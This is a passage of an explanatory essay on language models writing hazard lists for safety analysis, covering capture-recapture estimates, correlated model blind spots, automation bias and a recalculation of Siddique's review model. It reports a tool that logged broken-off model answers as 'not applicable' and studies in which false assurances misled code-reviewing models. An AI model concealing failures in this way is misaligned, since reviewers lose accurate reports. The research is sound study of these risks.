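Researchers who apply such estimates to language models make the same distinction. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) extrapolates from repeated queries to the number of theorems a model knows, and treats the result as an estimate of the model's knowledge. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many useful fragments of a prompt they had not yet found. Although they collected fragments from the web, a language model's suggestions and an automatic prompt optimiser, they say the estimate covers only what "this sampling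 process has not yet drawn".

When new hazards stop appearing, then, the engineer knows only that this model has no more to list for this prompt and this description. Changing the description is an easy way to check whether more remain. Tetteh and colleagues wrote three descriptions of their tool with the same components but different amounts of detail. Given the 490-word version, a pair of models raised all eight of the themes about managing AI tools that the researchers were looking for. Given the 66-word and 227-word versions, they raised four and three. The models also wrote more text from the longest description, and chance may explain part of the difference, but a company that had used only the original 227-word description would have missed five themes. At the clinic, the engineer could add notes from an afternoon with the nurses and run the model again. Any new hazards would show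 that the earlier runs had stopped too soon.

### What different models miss together

Lists from different developers' models may still be unsuitable for capture-recapture. The models should be less alike than ten runs of one model, but they are trained on much of the same public text and can miss the same hazards. Iqbal tested models from five developers on sensor readings, and none of the answers mentioned the danger of combinations of high readings, so comparing them would have shown agreement without revealing the omission.

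Tetteh and colleagues found a similar gap when they scanned four models' analyses of the STPA tool for 21 principles of good safety analysis. Claude Sonnet 4 raised 17 of the principles, and the other three models raised none of the remaining four. The scan looked for keywords, so it could have missed a principle expressed in unusual wording.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. It applies equally to two models that overlook the same hazard. If the first misses a share *p* of the hazards, the second misses a share *q*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

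*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If the correlation is 0, the misses are independent and both models miss a fraction *pq* of the hazards. Suppose a deployment has 100 hazards and each model misses 20. The next table compares the number of hazards that both miss with the number that capture-recapture would estimate from their lists.

| Correlation between misses | Hazards both models miss | Capture-recapture estimate |
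|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.26 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.36 | 9.8 | 1.5 |

As the models become more alike, the number of hazards they both miss rises but the estimate of that number falls, so the estimate is least accurate when it is lowest.

The correlations in the table were measured on a different task. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family, such as two sizes of one developer's model, and 0.26 across families. But choosing models from different families hardly changed how often both accepted the same false statement. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the verdicts and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and much of that variation came from differences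 in the models' accuracy. A company choosing a second model should therefore care at least as much about how many hazards the model finds as about who made it.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Using better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only 12 cases in which GPT and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, but the models were usually confident in those cases, so confidence scores would not have exposed most of the errors.

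How a company combines the models' lists also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. In a hazard analysis, a vote would remove any hazard that only one or two models had noticed. An engineer who wants to miss as few hazards as possible should keep every model's entries and have people reject the false ones, although this takes longer.

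Even then, some hazards may be missing from every list, and comparing models in pairs can't show how many. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for models' errors in general. A small example with three models and four hazards shows why.

| | Missed in case 1 by | Missed in case 2 by |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| Hazard 2 | A | A and B |
| Hazard 3 | B | A and C |
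| Hazard 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases each model misses two hazards, any two models share exactly one miss, and the correlation between every pair is zero. But in case 1 all three models miss hazard 1, while in case 2 each hazard is found by at least one model.

Chen also found that 67 models from 21 developers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because there were so few shared failures, and a wrong answer key could account for some of them. When models had to write out answers to difficult science questions instead of choosing from options, all of them failed on 12.7% of the questions. Listing hazards is even more open-ended, since nobody tells the model how many answers there are.

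Other researchers have studied whether models produce the same ideas, which is closer to the task of listing hazards. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended request from each of 25 models. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct style and ideas.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this evidence is weaker than it looks. The original researchers collected no human answers for comparison, and answers to the same request will always resemble each other somewhat. Some similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this. They also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, but the answers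 also contained 36 other comparisons, most of them rare. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

If hazards follow the same pattern, a few will appear on nearly every list and many will appear only occasionally. Capture-recapture misses the most hazards in this situation, but because the rare ones do appear sometimes, different prompts and more runs can bring out some of them. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the pattern may be less extreme for other subjects.

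Most of these studies measured wrong answers or similar sentences rather than missed hazards, so the correlation for hazard lists could be higher or lower. Even so, their results make it unwise to assume it is zero.

### Planting hazards to see who finds them

Another way to estimate what a search missed is to plant some hazards and count how many the analysts find. Mills proposed this for software defects in 1972. Suppose an engineer adds 20 known hazards to a copy of the clinic's design, and a team finds 16 of them along with 40 real ones. If the team also found 80% of the real hazards, there are 40/0.8 = 50 in all, and the team missed ten.

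A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. A model that misses 5% of hazards like the planted ones has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of finding all 59 of 59. A model that finds all 59 therefore probably misses fewer than 5%, at 95% confidence. To support a miss rate below 1%, it would have to find all 299 of 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. A model that finds 58 of 59 could still be missing up to about 8%.

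The calculation works only if each planted hazard is a separate test. If all 59 are drugs with the wrong maximum dose, a model that checks doses will find every one, and the engineer will have tested only one skill.

The planted hazards must also be as hard to find as the real ones. Briand and colleagues report Musa and colleagues' objection that planted software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. A planted defect may stand out because it contradicts the rest of the design, whereas a real one has already survived the designers' checks. Restoring defects that developers once made and later fixed would be more realistic, and the defects in Briand and colleagues' documents were restored in this way. But people had eventually noticed all of those defects, so they were probably easier to find than the ones nobody has noticed yet.

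Nobody can plant a type of hazard they haven't thought of. A model could find 299 planted software faults and still miss the "approve all" habit, because the test contained nothing about how nurses spend their time. The owners of T2 Laboratories didn't know about the second reaction, so they could not have planted it. A planted test therefore supports a claim only about the kinds of hazard in it, and the engineer should name those kinds whenever reporting the result.

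### A trial on one deployment

These methods can partly cover each other's weaknesses, so a trial could use them together. The researchers would choose one real deployment, such as a refill assistant that several clinics already use, and freeze a copy of its software, documents and control structure so that all the teams analyse the same version. This would prevent the problem in Schmidt and Herbig's comparison, where the plants were only supposedly identical.

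The researchers would then randomly assign teams to conditions. Some teams might work without the language model, some might see its list at the start, and others might see its list only after writing their own. Random assignment matters because teams that choose to use a model may also be more experienced or have more time. Every team should get the same number of hours, including any time spent checking the model's entries.

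The trial would need about 17 teams per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups, assuming that the share of hazards found varies between similar teams by about ten percentage points (one standard deviation). With six teams per group, it would probably detect only a difference of nearly 20 points or more. Three groups of 17 teams, with three people per team working for two days, would take 306 person-days, which is expensive for one company but affordable for a regulator or a group of AI developers.

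Each team's copy would contain about six planted hazards from a pool of 60, because a copy with all 60 would look absurd and the analysts would soon realise that the hazards were planted. The pool should include faults in the software, in updates to the model and in the way staff use it. For safety, the researchers should plant the software faults only in the copy. To test for hazards in staff habits, they could omit from the documents something that the clinics' staff already do, and give every team the chance to visit the clinics.

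Someone would first rewrite every entry as a scenario in the same format and remove anything that shows which team or model wrote it. Otherwise, an engineer who distrusted language models might reject a model's entry but accept a colleague's similar one. Two engineers would then separately decide which entries are real hazards and which describe the same hazard, and settle their differences. The researchers should also repeat the count with stricter and looser rules for matching entries. If two lists of 100 hazards share 80, a rule that matches only 40 of those would raise the estimated number of unlisted hazards from 5 to 90.

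A simple count would reward teams for finding trivial hazards. Suppose the merged list has 18 minor hazards and two that could kill a patient. A team that finds only the 18 minor ones has a recall of 90%, while a team that finds both deadly ones and ten minor ones has 60%. If a deadly hazard counts ten times as much as a minor one, the scores become 47% and 79%. Shebl's hospital teams disagreed widely about ten-point scores, so a few broad severity bands would be safer. People outside the teams should assign them. The researchers should fix the weights before they see any results and publish the unweighted scores as well.

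The trial could also test capture-recapture. The researchers know how many hazards they planted, so they could estimate that number from the overlaps between the teams' lists and check the error. For the real hazards, they could set aside a few lists unopened, use the others to predict how many new hazards those lists would add, and then open them. If the lists added 15 new hazards when the researchers had predicted two, the company would know not to trust the estimate of how many hazards remain unlisted.

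Finally, the researchers would store the dated lists and compare them with incidents over the next year or two. Because every team analysed the same deployment, the researchers could test all the lists against the same incidents, including those caused by hazards that nobody planted. The clinics should fix serious hazards as soon as the teams report them, even though this prevents some incidents that would have shown which teams were right. To make up for this, the clinics should also record near misses, including wrong renewals that a new safeguard blocks.

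## Engineers reviewing a hazard list written by a language model

A company that has a language model write its hazard list will usually ask an engineer to review it, delete the false entries and add the missing ones. Deleting is easier because each entry gives the engineer something to check. For the refill assistant, an engineer could test the entry "the record system returns yesterday's medicines list" in a few minutes. But if the list doesn't mention the "approve all" button, nothing in the list will prompt the engineer to talk to the nurses who press that button.

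The engineer may find fewer hazards with the list than by starting from a blank page. Suppose the list has 60 entries, grouped under messages, records and the pharmacy, and the clinic pays for eight hours of review. At six minutes an entry, checking takes six hours and leaves two for hazards the model missed. In those two hours the engineer will probably think of more problems with messages, records and the pharmacy, because the headings direct attention to those areas. A manager who watched the model write the list in ten minutes may also decide that six hours of review is enough, which would leave no time to look for missed hazards.

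Siddique calls this narrowing the "competence shadow" and adds that it can also happen when engineers think of a hazard the model left out but doubt themselves and drop it. Given two similar FMEA tables, an assessor can't tell which engineers searched for hazards themselves and which only corrected a model's draft. The danger is false assurance, meaning more confidence in a hazard list than its completeness justifies.

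### Missing what an aid does not flag

*Fault Trees* describes the experiment that most resembles reviewing a hazard list, although it involved no computer. People judged a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, which had branches such as "battery charge insufficient" and "fuel system defective", and one for all other problems. Experienced garage mechanics divided 100 failures among the branches. Some of them saw a version without three of the main branches and should have assigned those failures to "all other problems", but they increased that branch by only half as much as needed. They largely failed to notice that the diagram lacked these causes, even though they deal with them at work, and students did no better.

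Splitting one cause into two branches also made people think it was more important. A model that divides one data fault into ten entries could therefore make a hazard list look more thorough than it is and data faults seem more worrying than they should.

Overlooking hazards that a machine-written list omits is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and miss what it does not flag. Most of the evidence for this bias comes from aviation and medicine, so it applies to hazard analysis only by analogy.

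Skitka's *Automation* describes a test in which 80 students flew short simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that each required a button press. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed 41% of these, compared with 3% for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed 65% of these wrong instructions.

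Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid raised correct responses by about 13 percentage points on the events it announced, but it raised misses by about 38 points on the events it didn't. At these rates, an aid that missed more than a quarter of the events would do more harm than good, even if it never gave a wrong instruction. This is a rough estimate, because Skitka scored the two kinds of event differently, and people would probably rely less on an aid that missed so many events.

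In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Skitka told some of them that they must verify the aid's instructions, trained others about both kinds of error, and added the word "Verify" to the instructions that half of the crews saw. Neither these measures nor having a partner detectably reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. The training did reduce the number of wrong instructions that crews followed, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. People who have been warned can check an instruction they receive, but they have nothing to check when the aid fails to announce an event.

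Stronger warnings may work better. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three experiments in which people searched images on which a computer had marked suspicious areas. A mild statement about the computer's faults made no difference, but a more forceful one reduced over-reliance.

The comparison with engineers is imperfect because their task is easier in one way and harder in another. An engineer can think about a list for days, whereas the students had to react within ten seconds while doing another task. But the students' gauges displayed every event, and nothing shows an engineer a hazard that is missing from the list, so an engineer who stops searching may never find it.

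Professionals also follow wrong advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message, although five other indicators could have shown them there was no fire. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

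Experience gave more protection in a smaller test with brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings lowered the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but didn't change the share for very experienced readers.

These medical tests are about wrongly accepting what a machine reports, not overlooking what it leaves out, so they are more relevant to the risk ratings in a hazard list than to missing hazards. Language models' ratings were unreliable in the car-safety test by Wu and colleagues, and a reviewer who trusts the rest of an entry may also accept a rating that is too low.

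Reviewers can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first reading by either an AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI's first readings contained more false alarms. An engineer might likewise be good at removing a model's bad entries, but this would improve only the list's precision, not its recall.

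### What studies of hazard analysis have measured

Much less evidence comes from hazard analysis itself. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a small test of the Fraunhofer IKS tool on a manufacturing task shared by people and machines. With engineers checking each stage, the tool took less expert effort than the usual workshops and gave better results than an ordinary language model, but the list was less complete than one experts produced on their own. The published summary gives no figures and covers a single use case, so it can't show whether the engineers found less because of the model or because they spent less time.

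*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) argues the opposite, that a model can help engineers get around their own confirmation bias. This is reasonable, since an engineer who is convinced that a design is safe may never ask how it could fail. But the evaluation measures how many of the model's unsafe control actions and scenarios an engineer would accept as valid. A high acceptance rate could mean that the entries are good or that the engineer has become too trusting, and in either case it would not show what is missing from the list.

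Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under different arrangements while researchers record how the engineers divide their time and which of their own findings they keep. No such study seems to have been published, so companies are choosing how to use these tools based on theory and on experiments with students and radiologists.

### Four ways to divide the work

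Siddique's March 2026 paper models the competence shadow mathematically. It assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a language model finds 65%, and predicts the recall of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | The language model writes a list, and an engineer reviews and extends it | 68% |
| Independent lists | Three engineers and the language model work separately, and a lead analyst merges the lists | 88% |
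| Paperwork only | Engineers find the hazards, and the language model formats tables and cross-references standards | 84% |
| Human first | An engineer writes a list, then asks the language model for gaps | 90% |

In the model-first arrangement, the language model finds 65 of every 100 hazards. An engineer working normally would find about 30 of the other 35. Siddique multiplies the engineer's usual 85% by four reductions: 0.8 because the list frames the search, 0.3 because only 30% of the time is left for exploring, 0.7 because the engineer drops some findings that the language model doesn't share, and 0.6 because managers cut the schedule by 40%. The result is about 8.6%, and the total is

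0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

The engineer therefore adds three hazards instead of 30. The time that goes into checking accounts for most of the loss.

The other results come from shorter calculations. When engineers write their list first, they find 85% of the hazards. The language model could find 65% of the rest, but this figure falls by 30% because the engineer's list steers the language model, then by another 30% because the engineer rejects some good suggestions. The total is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90. When the language model does only paperwork, the engineer's 85% falls to 84% because of a 3% chance that the paperwork will include a safety judgement that spoils half of the analysis.

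For independent lists, the formula subtracts two kinds of missed hazard:

1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.88

The first subtraction, 12 percentage points, is for blind spots that everyone shares. The second, less than 0.1 percentage points, is for hazards that three engineers and the language model all miss by chance.

Siddique assumed all of these inputs, choosing values that seemed consistent with research on automation bias, and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 68% and the 90% follow from these assumptions, and nobody has observed a team of engineers get either result.

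### Recalculating the model

At least one of the published figures doesn't follow from the assumptions. Siddique derives the recall that a language model needs before the model-first arrangement does as well as an engineer alone. With h for the engineer's recall and s for the product of the four reductions, the threshold is

h(1 − s) / (1 − sh)

Here s is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10, so the threshold is about 0.84. The paper gives it as 0.74. With a language model whose recall is 74%, the arrangement would reach a recall of only 76%, nine points below the engineer alone. A company that relied on the printed figure could approve a tool that, by the paper's own reckoning, makes its analyses worse.

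The comparison in the table is also uneven, because the independent arrangement has three engineers and the others have one. With one engineer, the independent arrangement's recall falls from 88% to 84%, just below the baseline. With three engineers and no language model, recall would be 87.8%, so the language model adds almost nothing to the published 88%. Giving the model-first arrangement three reviewers would raise its recall from 68% to 73%.

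But the 84% is unfairly low in another respect, because Siddique subtracts the 12 points for shared blind spots only from the independent arrangement. An engineer who reviews a language model's list can share the model's blind spots just as easily. The next table recalculates every arrangement with one engineer, first without shared blind spots and then with the same blind spots in all of them.

| Arrangement, one engineer | No shared blind spots | Shared blind spots in all |
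|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 78% |
| Model first | 68% | 66% |
| Independent lists | 95% | 84% |
| Paperwork only | 84% | 77% |
| Human first | 90% | 81% |

Independent lists now do better than the human-first arrangement in both columns. Part of this advantage arises because, in the formulas, an engineer rejects 30% of the language model's good suggestions in the human-first arrangement, but the lead analyst rejects none when merging lists. If the lead analyst also rejected 30%, the advantage would shrink to one or two points, which is far too small to matter when the inputs are guesses.

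How the formula treats time matters much more. Siddique writes that a shortened schedule also affects the engineer's first list in the human-first arrangement, but the formula leaves this out. A 15% cut, which Siddique considers typical for independent lists, would reduce human first from 90% to 81%. The 40% cut applied to the model-first arrangement would reduce it to 67%, slightly below model first. Restoring the full schedule to the model-first arrangement would raise it only from 68% to 70%. So if these assumptions are roughly right, a company that asks engineers to write their own list first must also protect their time to keep the benefit.

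The formulas also assume that an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% as many hazards. People usually find the obvious hazards early, so the real loss could be smaller. The second assumption is that the engineer is as good at finding the hazards the language model missed as any others. The missed hazards are likely to be obscure, which would make the real result worse.

### When reviewing a model's list would still help

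The quality of the review would matter much less with a good enough language model. If the model found 95% of the hazards, the model-first arrangement would have a recall of just over 95% by Siddique's formula, even with all four reductions, which is ten points higher than the engineer alone. The model-first arrangement has higher recall than the human-first one once the language model's own recall passes about 91%.

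The assumption that an unaided engineer finds 85% of hazards may also be too generous. Shebl's two hospital teams together listed failures that covered only 59% of the reported incidents. If an engineer working alone found 59% of the hazards, the recall a language model needs for model-first review to beat the unaided engineer would drop from 84% to 56%. With a model whose recall is 65%, model-first review would find 67% of the hazards, eight points more than the engineer would find without a model. Human-first review would still do better, at 72%. Siddique says that the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values, but the conclusion that model-first review lowers quality depends on the engineer being a good deal better than the language model.

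Unaided experts can miss obvious things. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a test in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it. HAZOP teams get tired in the afternoon, run out of time and skip the review of startup. A language model that goes through every guide word could well find more than such a team, even if the person checking its output does little.

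This is the best argument for model-first review, and it could already be right for some companies. But a company needs to know its language model's recall on its own kind of system, and existing tests mostly measure precision, or recall against lists that were easy to match.

### Writing a list before seeing the machine's

The order of the work is easy to change, and researchers have tested its effect in medical imaging. In one pair of experiments, people looked for rare cancers in mammograms with a computer that marked suspicious areas. They missed fewer cancers when they had to search each image themselves before seeing the marks than when the marks appeared immediately, without raising more false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them in only 34% of trials. Engineers might therefore seldom use a language model if their company leaves the choice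 entirely to them.

Radiologists have a related rule for reports written by people, which is to read previous reports only after interpreting the new images. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, an article on veterinary imaging, repeats this advice and uses the term "satisfaction of report" for missing a finding because an earlier report didn't mention it. It also warns that such an error can carry over from one examination to the next. Omissions from a hazard list can carry over in the same way if each five-yearly review starts from the previous one.

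Siddique cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found more generally that forcing people to think for themselves significantly reduces over-reliance on AI. None of this research involved hazard lists, and finding a spot in an image is a much narrower task than imagining how a clinic could harm someone. Still, the effect was in the same direction across the experiments, and a plausible explanation is that people can't anchor on a list they haven't seen.

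At the clinic, an engineer could spend an afternoon with the nurses, write a list of hazards and save a dated copy before opening the language model's list. If the engineer later doubted the "approve all" entry and deleted it because the language model didn't have it, a colleague could compare the saved copy with the revised list and ask why. The clinic could also require a written reason for deleting any entry, whether a person or the language model wrote it.

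For a large plant, having engineers do a full analysis before the model does its own would save no time. A company could use that order only for the sections where an accident would be worst, and have engineers start from the model's list elsewhere. Engineers could also spend one hour on each section before seeing the model's output, which would make their search less thorough but keep it independent.

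### A language model as the reviewer

Some companies will be tempted to give the review to a second language model. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested something similar with computer code. They asked language models to judge whether functions from real software were safe, using a version of each function with a security flaw and a repaired version. The models also received notes from a program that analyses code. Some of these notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing.

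False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that the models detected by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. The pattern held across 11 model configurations and more than 16,000 judgements. In a preliminary test with 30 pairs of functions, presenting the notes as a checklist cut the number of pairs that the model judged correctly from 10 to 5 or 6. After working through the checklist, the model called more of the functions safe.

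The safeguards column of a hazard worksheet contains many assurances, such as "nurse reviews draft" for the refill assistant. If language models treat hazard lists as they treat code, a second model would probably question an alarming entry but accept that safeguard. The evidence is indirect, but it is a good reason to have someone check the safeguards first, and to do so in the clinic.

Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. Having them check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing them which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. The method is limited for hazard analysis because the models could find the truth in the code they were given, but no document at the clinic records that the nurses press the button without reading.

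### Hazards of the analysis tool

The software that produces a hazard list can fail too. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own tool. Its controllers include the language model, the automatic checks on its output, the program that compares several models' lists, the gate that controls which reports can go out, and the engineer on call. The hazards the team found include unlogged calls to the language model. The vendor can also change the model, or the tool's standing instructions can change, between two runs without anyone noticing.

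Suppose the clinic runs the analysis in March and again in June, and the second list is 20 entries shorter. The list could be shorter only because the vendor switched to a model that writes less, but the director might conclude that the vendor fixed 20 problems. Without a record of which model wrote each list, nobody could tell which explanation is right.

Tetteh and colleagues turned the hazards into eight rules and tied each one to a part of the program. Several rules require the records the director would need to compare the two runs. Another stops the tool from producing a PDF or sending an email when the automatic checks find errors, until someone fixes the errors or an engineer writes down a reason for overriding the block. The engineer can always read the faulty analysis, so it can be repaired.

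They also tested whether language models could derive the eight rules from a description of the tool. Two Claude models together raised all eight, and two older OpenAI models raised three. The Claude models also raised all eight for a code-review tool whose description didn't mention logs or model versions. The models' instructions already contained the eight rules, which weakens the evidence that the models discovered them. However, the two OpenAI models raised six of the eight in a run without any such instructions, so at least some of the rules follow from the design.

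A separate set of 21 rules governs how the tool writes its analyses, for instance by forbidding it to invent safety standards. On 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, these rules raised the share of fully safe results from 10% to 80%. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. The 21 rules usefully improve how the tool writes, but this result doesn't show that its lists contain more of the real hazards.

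The automatic checks can also fail to detect what the model left out. In one analysis of the tool, Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots for unsafe control actions, and every action had a link to a hazard and a rule to prevent it. The checks would have given the same result if the model had overlooked an entire controller. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that the lists can still miss failure modes specific to a field, and that no practising safety engineers have scored them independently.

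A completed table can even hide a failure that the software logged. When one model's answers for eight slots broke off partway through, the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable". An engineer who reads only the table could easily think the model had assessed those hazards and ruled them out. "Analysis failed" would be a safer label.

None of the eight rules deals with an engineer who trusts the list too much, though some of the 21 writing rules touch on this. They require the tool to show a warning that its analysis is not exhaustive and, after each part, a prompt for anything the engineer wants to add. But the word "Verify" on every instruction did not help Skitka's students notice unannounced events, and the mild warnings in the image-search experiments had no effect. The tool's prompts also come after the engineer has read the model's entries. Since the tool can already withhold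 a PDF until the checks pass, its developers could similarly hide the model's hazards until the engineer has saved their own list.
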